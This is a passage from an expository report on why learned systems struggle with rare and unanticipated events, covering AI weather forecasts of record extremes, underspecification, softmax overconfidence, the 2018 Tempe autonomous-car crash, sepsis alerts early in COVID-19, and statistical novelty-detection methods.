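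g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed around the centre, g is gravity, and f depends on latitude. For example, if the wind is 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre and f is 0.00005 per second, the pressure surface must rise by about 5.4 metres for each kilometre outward.

The cyclones in ERA5 satisfied this balance at every distance from the centre. Forecasts from both the fully trained models and the models trained without strong cyclones violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The balance implied wind speeds about as high as those forecast, but with the peak too far from the centre. Within the uncertainty, the fully trained models were no more consistent with the balance than the others, even though they forecast the storms' strength far better.

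So failure to satisfy this balance does not explain why one group of models failed on Category 5 storms and the other did not. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the lack of comparable storms in the training data, and that forcing the models to satisfy the balance might not help. Violations of the balance would also be a poor warning signal for these models, because they occur in useful forecasts as well as bad ones.

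### A test on real records

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), a preprint by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, took its test events from real weather. *Science Advances* published it in 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

Zhang and colleagues divided the land surface, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 for 1979–2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many.

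They then compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They mainly used root mean square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large errors. Over the whole year, the learned models did better than HRES on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather did better on temperature at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes). For record-breaking values, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The learned models also forecast too few records, and the further a value went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated it.

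Zhang and colleagues say the models behave as if they had "an implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme value in their training data. They see this as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the finding "not unexpected" and a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

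### Why a perfect forecast underestimates records

The underestimation may also have a cause unrelated to training data. Suppose the temperature's departure from normal is the sum of a signal that a forecaster can know in advance and unpredictable noise. The two are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best possible forecast is the signal. Its errors average zero over all days, and on days when the forecast is 3, the outcome averages 3.

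On days when the outcome was 3, the signal was sometimes 2 and the noise 1, and sometimes the reverse. Since the signal and the noise have the same distribution and add up to 3, each averages 1.5. The perfect forecast therefore averages 1.5, half the actual outcome. It averages 2 for outcomes of 4 and 2.5 for outcomes of 5. The shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, even though the forecast has no cap.

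*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that forecasts of the average outcome will, on average, be too low for any group of outcomes selected for exceeding a threshold. If the forecaster has the same information, raising the threshold never reduces this shortfall. This matters for GraphCast and similar models because their training minimises squared error, which pushes each forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes.

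Testing only on extreme outcomes can also reward bad forecasts, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. The table compares the perfect forecast with two alternatives in the worked case.

| Forecast | RMSE on all days | Average forecast when the outcome is 3 | RMSE when the outcome is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.66 |
| Twice the signal | 1.41 | 3.0 | 1.41 |
| The signal plus fresh noise | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.94 |

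A forecaster who doubles every signal is worse overall but looks better when tested only on extreme days, because that test leaves out the days when the exaggeration was wrong.

The last row is a simple version of a single physics-based run such as HRES, which calculates one possible course of the weather rather than an average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that a test on observed records favours such a run because it does not shrink towards the average. The worked case does not support this, because the fresh noise is unrelated to the real noise, so the single run falls just as short on average and has a larger RMSE. Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a run with unrelated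 noise would be above it only about half the time.

Selection can therefore explain why the learned models underestimate records and why the error grows, but not why HRES did better. HRES might have had more information about the coming extremes, its forecasts might have been exaggerated, or the comparison might have favoured it in some other way.

Zhang and colleagues added tests to address the dilemma. In one, they selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. They also compared how many records each model correctly forecast at a given rate of false alarms, and HRES again did better.

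### Two versions of the truth

The result also depends on which data count as the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual convention of scoring the main learned models against ERA5, the dataset they had trained on, and HRES against HRES-fc0, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored all the models against each dataset in turn.

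The ranking of GraphCast and HRES on heat records depended on the dataset used to score them. For two-day forecasts of heat records in ERA5, GraphCast had an RMSE of 1.42 K against ERA5, and HRES had 2.27 K. When the same forecasts of the same records were scored against HRES-fc0, GraphCast had an RMSE of 1.40 K and HRES had 0.87 K. When each model was scored against its own dataset, HRES had the lower error, 0.87 K compared with 1.42 K for GraphCast. The ranking also reversed when the researchers selected cases in which both models had forecast a heat record.

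ERA5 and HRES-fc0 often disagree about whether a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, with only 317,268 in both. Much of the ranking for temperature may therefore reflect differences between the datasets rather than in the ability to forecast extremes.

Two results still support Zhang and colleagues. HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records, whichever dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used. In the original study, HRES also outperformed a version of GraphCast when both were scored against HRES-fc0. That version had been trained further on HRES-fc0 data from 2016–2021, which included the test year, so neither an unfamiliar dataset nor a lack of recent examples seems a good explanation for its worse performance.

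### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A forecaster can avoid much of the selection problem by giving probabilities. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, each showing a different possible course of the weather. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed a record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the record is broken and 0.04 if it is not. Because the score covers every day, it penalises false alarms as well as missed records.

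Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, over land in 2022. They used a Brier score and a second score that also measures the size of forecast errors beyond the record. When forecasts made two days ahead were checked against ERA5, the learned ensembles did 18–34% better than IFS-ENS on the second score for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. The advantage shrank at longer lead times. For wind, three of the learned ensembles did better than IFS-ENS at the record level, while the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did 29% worse.

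They also moved the threshold further beyond the old record, in steps based on how much the monthly extreme usually varies from year to year. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the advantage for heat grew to 55–62%. However, only 28 cases, each a single grid cell at a single time, exceeded the record by that much, and neighbouring cells may have belonged to the same heatwave.

A model can score better here without better forecasts of the records that occurred. About 99% of the learned model WeatherNext 2's improvement over IFS-ENS on heat records at two days came from cases without a record, in which IFS-ENS had given too much probability to one. On the heat records that did occur, WeatherNext 2 was 3% worse than IFS-ENS by a score that covers the full range of the forecast. Fewer false alarms are valuable to a weather service, but they are weak evidence that a model can extrapolate.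 The results for cold records are better evidence, because at two standard deviations all four learned ensembles reduced the part of the error that came from records that happened.

Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, on a finer grid and up to five days ahead. They compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast with the physics-based ensemble, using HRES-fc0 as the truth. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

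A simple statistical correction removed most of the difference in missed records. After the researchers adjusted the physics-based ensemble using its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, only 9–16% of records fell outside its range. Its Brier score improved by only 14%, so the learned models kept an advantage on that measure. Even so, the raw ensemble seems to have missed so many records mostly because its spread and average level were off, which would make those misses a poor argument for learned models.

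When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, their results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble sometimes had the better Brier score for records. They therefore turned to measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against these measurements, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of either learned ensemble.

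Some of the records Wessel and colleagues used may also not have been new to WeatherNext 2. They defined a record by the years 1979–2017, but the version of the model that made the forecasts for 2022 had trained on data through 2021. That data could have included values from 2018–2021 that matched some of the 2022 records for the same place and month. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using 1979–2021 as their baseline.

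### How new is a local record?

Suppose a town's April record is 31 °C, and one April the temperature reaches 32 °C. The training data of a global weather model probably include 32 °C in that town in May, and in many other towns in April. Zhang and colleagues treat the new record as out-of-distribution because it exceeds every value in the data for that place and month, but the weather pattern behind it may be ordinary in the training data.

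According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), the learned models GraphCast and AIFS forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data. The review attributes this to "translocation", in which a model applies what it learned from similar events elsewhere. The models in the cyclone experiment seem to have done the same when their training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean.

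The experiment that removed strong cyclones from the whole tropics was a harder test, and its result does not conflict with good forecasts of local records. The selection problem also affects it less. Sun and colleagues chose their test storms for being extreme, which could make any forecast look too weak. But they tested all versions of FourCastNet on the same storms, so the difference between the versions must come from the training data.

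The study's design is strong, but its evidence covers only one model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other learned weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way. Testing this takes a lot of computing. Training one FourCastNet took about a week on four graphics processors, so training all 25 took about 700 processor-days, and newer models need more.

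Newer models have been better at cyclones in some respects. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. One of them, FGN, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than IFS-ENS for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. Both learned models in the 2025 test still forecast peak winds that were too weak, while IFS-ENS was closer to the actual winds. They reproduced the link between strong wind and low pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88 in HRES-fc0. But no one had removed strong cyclones from their training data, so the results do not show how these models would handle a kind of storm absent from that data.

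The disagreement is therefore about Zhang and colleagues' claim of a structural cap. Their records are weak evidence for a cap, because selection produces the same pattern and the temperature rankings depend on the reference data. The two preprints are good evidence that learned ensembles can forecast heat beyond a local record at least as well as the physics-based ensemble of 2022. They do not show that these models can forecast an extreme with no counterpart anywhere in the data, and Wessel and colleagues say their results leave this open.

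People can supply some of the missing data for a gray swan because they know what to simulate. Sun and colleagues suggest adding strong cyclones from physics-based models to the training set. Researchers would still have to place these storms in a realistic global circulation without causing unphysical forecasts. In the meantime, Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based models alongside learned ones, so that forecasters also have a prediction that does not depend on records of a similar storm.

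## Why unanticipated events are hardest for learned systems

The tank's classifier would probably label the pump trip with the frozen gauge as "pump trip", and operators who trusted the label would let the tank run dry. The argument that learned systems cope worst with events of this kind has five premises:

1. The training data contain only what somebody recorded or imagined.
2. Training leaves the system's behaviour outside those data largely undetermined.
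3. A fixed set of outputs forces the system to give one of its prepared answers.
4. The system may report high confidence in that answer.
5. The event is over before there are data to learn from.

If all five premises are true, operators receive an answer that no test has covered, they can't distinguish it from the usual answers, and nobody can retrain the system in time. But each premise has exceptions, and the evidence for some is weaker than for others.

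### The data contain only what people recorded or imagined

A rare event that no designer foresaw will usually be missing from both logs and fault libraries, because a log contains only the events that occurred while it was being kept and a fault library contains only the faults that somebody chose to simulate.

Designers can partly overcome the limits of their imagination by choosing faults at random. If a simulator of the tank kept picking two faults and two starting times, it would eventually trip the pump and freeze the gauge together, even if nobody had thought of that pair. But it would combine only faults that somebody had programmed, and somebody would still have to work out the right response to each combination.

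Engineers often respond to a gap in the data by collecting more examples. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, questions how practical this is, because each new sensor, and each new set of conditions for that sensor, requires another large collection. Engineers also can't collect examples of an event they haven't thought of. They can photograph traffic signs partly hidden by leaves, one of her examples, only because they know about that problem.

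### Training leaves behaviour outside the data undetermined

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) makes this premise precise. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different systems whose average loss on the training distribution P is about equally close to the minimum. A test set drawn from P can't distinguish these systems, so arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used at the start of training, determine which one the designer gets. The systems can still perform very differently on data from other distributions.

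Suppose training could produce either of two rules for recognising a pump trip at the tank, one that depends on the inflow meter and one that depends on the level gauge.

| Situation | Rule: inflow is zero | Rule: level falls 20 cm a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Normal | Normal |
| Pump trip, as in the logs | Pump trip | Pump trip |
| Pump trip with frozen gauge | Pump trip | Normal |
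| Rupture of the inlet pipe | Normal | Pump trip |

The rules agree on normal running and on every pump trip in the logs, so they get the same test score. They disagree on both events that the logs lack, but the designer cannot tell from the score which rule the classifier uses.

Underspecification can occur even when a model's equations are exactly right. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people I changes at the rate

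dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Here N is the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic S is almost equal to N, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference.

For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the starting value of D they used for the fitting determined the forecast.

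They then looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones.

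The researchers found a similar pattern in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared ten versions that differed only in their random starting values for the final stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the unfamiliar camera type, but their test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation.

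A related problem is shortcut learning, in which a system relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but that the designer did not want it to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a typical symptom, in which a network labels the same object differently in different surroundings.

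Some shortcuts improve a system's score on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so a system that ignored them would have scored worse. Retraining with another random seed would not remove such a shortcut. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a system without the shortcut could score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

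Later research has not removed the problem. *Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) still described shortcut learning as widespread, and sketched a way to detect it with topology, the mathematics of shape. But behaviour that the training data do not determine is not necessarily random. In the cyclone experiment, the models trained without strong cyclones all failed in much the same way.

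The best objection is that designers can determine some of the behaviour that the data leave open. Epidemiologists deal with the ambiguity in their models by taking D from studies of patients, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that training can favour systems with a required property without lowering their ordinary scores. They also recommend stress tests, which check behaviour on specially chosen inputs. At the tank, a designer could require the classifier to compare both flows with the level, which would help with many events, including some that nobody had foreseen. The premise therefore applies to behaviour that designers neither constrained nor tested, and they have to know which properties matter before they can constrain or test for them.

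### A fixed set of outputs forces an answer

The tank's classifier has three labels and no way to decline to answer. Adding a fourth label, "unknown", might not be enough, since the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 already had one.

The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m., a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened from the car's data.

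The driving system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle's goal would usually be to continue along its lane.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
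| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's previous positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The designers had also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. The system could still have predicted a crossing from the speed of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

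By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the woman. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, and had decided that the car should not brake hard if doing so would only reduce the force of a collision. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

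The crash shows that an "unknown" label is useless if the system responds to it unsafely. The system used the label several times, but responded by assuming that the object would stay where it was. The crash is weaker evidence about machine learning, because the designers had chosen the goals, the rule for discarding positions and the braking delay.

It is also questionable whether the event was unanticipated. In the NTSB's view, Uber should have anticipated the risk of pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators said they occasionally met such pedestrians, and operator training covered this situation. So the company had foreseen this kind of event but relied on the operator to handle it.

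After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere and to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes. In the company's simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that the designers had fixed this problem, but little evidence of how the car would handle another one they hadn't anticipated.

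A fixed set of outputs can also be an advantage if one of them is safe in most situations. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. According to Volvo, with its braking on, the car would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulated versions of the crash and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo's system also had to recognise that something was in the way. But it needed much less information to brake than Uber's system needed to predict where she was going.

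### The system may report high confidence

A neural network classifier usually calculates a number called a logit for each label, then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_r e^(f_r)

Here f_k is the logit for label k, and the sum is over all labels. With two labels and logits of 2 and 1, the first label's probability is e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. If both logits become five times as large, it rises to e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁵), or about 99.3%, because softmax with two labels depends only on the difference between the logits, which has grown from 1 to 5.

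Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a common type of network. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs divides its inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, the logits for an input x are f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the offsets a are fixed.

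As an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. Its logits are then αVx + a, so the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to α, apart from a constant. The probability of the leading label therefore approaches 100%, whether or not that label is right. The proof covers almost every direction, provided that no two labels have identical rows in V, and identical rows would be very unusual in a trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger to reach a given probability.

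Hein and colleagues also tried this on trained networks by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on small photographs in ten categories, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

The theorem describes the events that are easiest to detect by other means. Suppose a replacement inflow meter at the tank reports litres instead of cubic metres, so the classifier receives 2,000 instead of 2. A check against the declared range of 0 to 2.5 would catch this immediately. But when the pump trips and the gauge freezes, every reading is within its usual range. If the classifier is confident in that case, it is because the readings resemble those of an ordinary pump trip.

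Other results in the same paper are more relevant to inputs like these. The network trained on the ten categories of photographs had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with different categories. Its confidence fell on unfamiliar images, but not enough to separate them well from familiar ones. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

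The researchers then trained a network to be uncertain about noise and about the most misleading variations of it. Average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, an even guess among ten labels, and ordinary accuracy did not get worse. But average confidence on the CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 76%. The training worked best on images that looked nothing like the familiar ones.

A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proved that adding a suitably designed extra class to a neural network prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. In ReLU networks, the extra class outweighs the original ones as the input moves far from the data. High confidence in the wrong answer is harder to prevent when a new event looks familiar, and this problem matters more at the tank.

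### The event is over before there are data to learn from

The tank empties 15 minutes after the water stops coming in, and ten of those minutes pass before the classifier has a complete set of readings from the new event. Nobody has labelled those readings, and even with labels, a single event would be a poor basis for retraining. In the Tempe crash, the first detection came only 5.6 seconds before impact.

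The premise is weaker for events that last longer or occur in many places. Data from the first plant affected can be used to train the system at the second, as long as operators at the first plant share it and somebody updates the system. Systems that can use new information without retraining may be another exception, and a later section covers tests of language-model agents that try to do so.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

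COVID-19 was a new disease for every learned system in American hospitals, including the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, examined whether alerts had increased. They collected scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, and aligned the data by the week of each health system's first COVID-19 case. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one per patient per day.

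| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35%, while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients. But even if all the patients no longer in the hospitals had been ones without alerts, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The rest of the increase came from additional alerts.

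Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. The additional alerts were not necessarily errors, since many of the new patients may have had sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, later found sepsis caused by the virus in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals. That figure covers March 2020 to November 2022, so it is only a rough guide to the first weeks.

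Even correct alerts could have prompted the wrong response. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, so the procedures might not have suited COVID-19. The "pump trip" label at the tank could also prompt the wrong response when the gauge is frozen.

It was also not obvious that hospitals should switch the alerts off. False alerts can be common in any case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports six false alerts for every true one at its chosen threshold. But alerts can also help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alert systems. This is an association, and it does not show what the Epic model achieved in 2020.

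The study supports some of the five premises better than others. The model's training data could not have included COVID-19, and the model continued to score patients as usual. Without accuracy data, nobody can tell whether it was overconfident or how it had generalised. The last premise partly failed, because the change lasted long enough for nurses to notice and for the university to respond.

### Whether rules and people do better

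Hand-written rules also fail on unanticipated events. The operators' instruction to wait until the gauge reaches 1 metre fails when the gauge freezes. Cummings describes a driverless shuttle that stopped behind a reversing truck. The truck driver expected the shuttle to back up, but it had no rule for this and could not drive in reverse, so the two collided.

People can inspect a written rule for faults. A designer reading a rule that relies on a gauge can ask what happens if the gauge is wrong and quickly find the problem. Designers can't read a neural network's millions of parameters this way, so they have to think of a specific failure, such as a frozen gauge, and then test the network on it. Rules based on physical relations can also remain valid in new situations, as a weather model's equations do when a storm breaks a record.

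People do not reliably do better. At Three Mile Island, trained and attentive operators misread the state of the reactor. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site. But the operator had spent 34% of her driving time looking down, and the NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of automation. The fair comparison for a learned system is therefore a person who has been watching a system that rarely needs help.

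Cummings argued in 2021 that people still have an essential advantage in what she called top-down reasoning, the use of expectations and knowledge of causes to fill in missing information. For example, a driver can recognise a stop sign behind leaves. She thought machine learning worked well for what Rasmussen called skill-based behaviour but could not provide the reasoning that uncertain situations require. The stop sign is weak support for this, because a system can learn to recognise partly hidden signs from enough photographs of them. Her broader claim predates agents built on language models, so the later tests of those agents are better evidence of what learned systems can do now.

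### Broad training and familiar parts

Broader training data leave fewer events that are new to the system. Developers often pretrain a network on a very large general collection, then train it further on examples of the task. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, ResNet-50 averaged 25.9% accuracy and BiT 52.0%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, BiT led by only about 10 points. BiT's larger size may account for some of the difference.

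Pretraining did not remove the underspecification. The researchers made 30 versions of BiT from the same pretrained network and changed only how the final training started. Pairs of versions disagreed on 25.3% of ObjectNet images, compared with 9.4% of ordinary photographs of the same types of object.

A test on the language model BERT had a similar result. The researchers pretrained it five times with different random seeds, then trained 20 versions of each copy to judge how similar two sentences were. The 100 versions scored similarly on the task but differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about men's and women's occupations. BERT and BiT are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that the general problem persists in foundation models.

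Many new events are also combinations of familiar parts. Shin and colleagues trained separate detectors for reactor faults, and these recognised most pairs of faults even though the training data contained no pairs. This is a strong objection to the claim that learned systems cannot handle anything new, but it is weaker when one fault hides the other, as when a frozen gauge hides a falling water level.

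### The claim that survives

A learned system can respond correctly to an event that nobody anticipated, because the event may resemble something in its training data or consist of parts that it recognises. But if the event differs from the training data in a way that changes the right response, a high test score is no evidence that the system will respond correctly, and the system's own high confidence is only weak evidence.

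This is also true of an anticipated event that is missing from the data, such as the pipe rupture. But designers who have foreseen a rupture can simulate it, test the classifier on it and write a rule for it. Designers can't deliberately do this for an event they haven't thought of, so the system's response gets its first real test when the event happens.

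## Recognising new events by comparison with past data

The tank's designers can prepare for events that nobody has thought of by adding a novelty detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The designers do not have to describe the new event, because the detector only compares current readings with past ones. An alarm would at least warn operators not to rely on the classifier's label.

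### Anomalous, novel or unknown

Anomaly detection looks for departures from a pattern, usually normal running, so a familiar fault counts as an anomaly. Novelty detection looks for inputs unlike anything in the training data, faults included. Open-set recognition also has to name the known events, so it combines a classifier with the option of rejecting an input as unknown. At the tank, the ideal outputs would be:

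| Task | Normal running | Pump trip | Pipe rupture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, trained on normal running | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Novelty detection, trained on all the logs | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Open-set recognition | "Normal" | "Pump trip" | "Unknown" |

Researchers use the names loosely. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, follow a survey that treats open-set recognition as out-of-distribution detection with several known classes, and one-class novelty detection as the same problem with a single known class. (This is a different group from the one behind the CPR1000 classifier.)

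### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest detector raises an alarm if the classifier's largest softmax probability, max_k p_k, is below a threshold. If the logits for normal, pump trip and stuck valve are 1, 6 and 0, the largest probability is 99.1%, so the detector accepts the input as a pump trip.

Logits of −5, 0 and −6 also give 99.1%, because the differences between them are the same. The energy score uses the logits f_c themselves, so it also reflects their overall level:

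E = T log Σ_c e^(f_c/T)

T is a constant that designers often set to 1. The first set of logits then has a score of 6.01 and the second a score of 0.01. A low score suggests a new input, because training tends to raise the correct label's logit on familiar inputs, so an input that raises none of the logits may be new. Some papers reverse the sign, so that a high score suggests a new input.

That tendency may not hold far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that the gap between the largest logit and the others usually grows without limit there. If the largest logit also grows, the energy score rises and the detector accepts the input.

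Both scores also miss any change in the data that the classifier ignores. If the tank's classifier recognises pump trips by the inflow meter alone, a frozen level gauge does not change the logits, so no score calculated from them can reveal the fault.

### Distance from the training data

A detector can instead measure the distance from an input x to the nearest training example x_i:

d(x) = min_i ‖x − x_i‖

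Designers first put the readings on a common scale, since otherwise a change of units would change the result. They can also measure distance between features, the numbers that a neural network calculates from the readings before it outputs a label.

This method is more likely to catch the frozen gauge. Five minutes after an ordinary pump trip, the level has fallen by a metre. If the gauge still shows 3 metres, the readings no longer match any trip in the logs, and the mismatch grows by 20 centimetres a minute. Whether the alarm comes in time depends on the threshold and on how heavily the scale weights the level.

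Ordinary distance ignores the way readings vary together. Suppose demand on the tank changed from day to day, so that operators raised or lowered both flows together. Each flow averages 2 cubic metres a minute with a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.96. An inflow and outflow of 2.3 are then as far from the average as an inflow of 1.7 with an outflow of 2.3, although only the second combination is strange. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

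d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how closely the readings move together. The distance is 1.5 for the first combination and 10.6 for the second.

### T-squared and squared prediction error

Plants with hundreds of instruments often use principal component analysis, which replaces the readings with a few combinations, called components, that account for most of the variation in past data. The calculation has four steps:

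1. Subtract each reading's past average and divide by its standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. Find the directions p_i in which past data varied most, with variances λ_i, and keep the first few.
3. For a new input, calculate its position along each kept direction, t_i = p_iᵀz.
4. Calculate T² = Σ t_i²/λ_i and the squared prediction error, SPE = ‖z − Σ t_i p_i‖².

T² measures how extreme the input is along the usual directions of variation. SPE measures the variation those directions leave unexplained. In the two-flow example, the first direction is the two flows rising or falling together, which has a variance of 1.96. The second direction is the difference between them, which has a variance of only 0.04, and the designer drops it.

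| Situation | Inflow | Outflow | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy day | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Exceptionally busy day | 2.8 | 2.8 | 16.3 | 0 |
| Flows that disagree | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0 | 4.5 |

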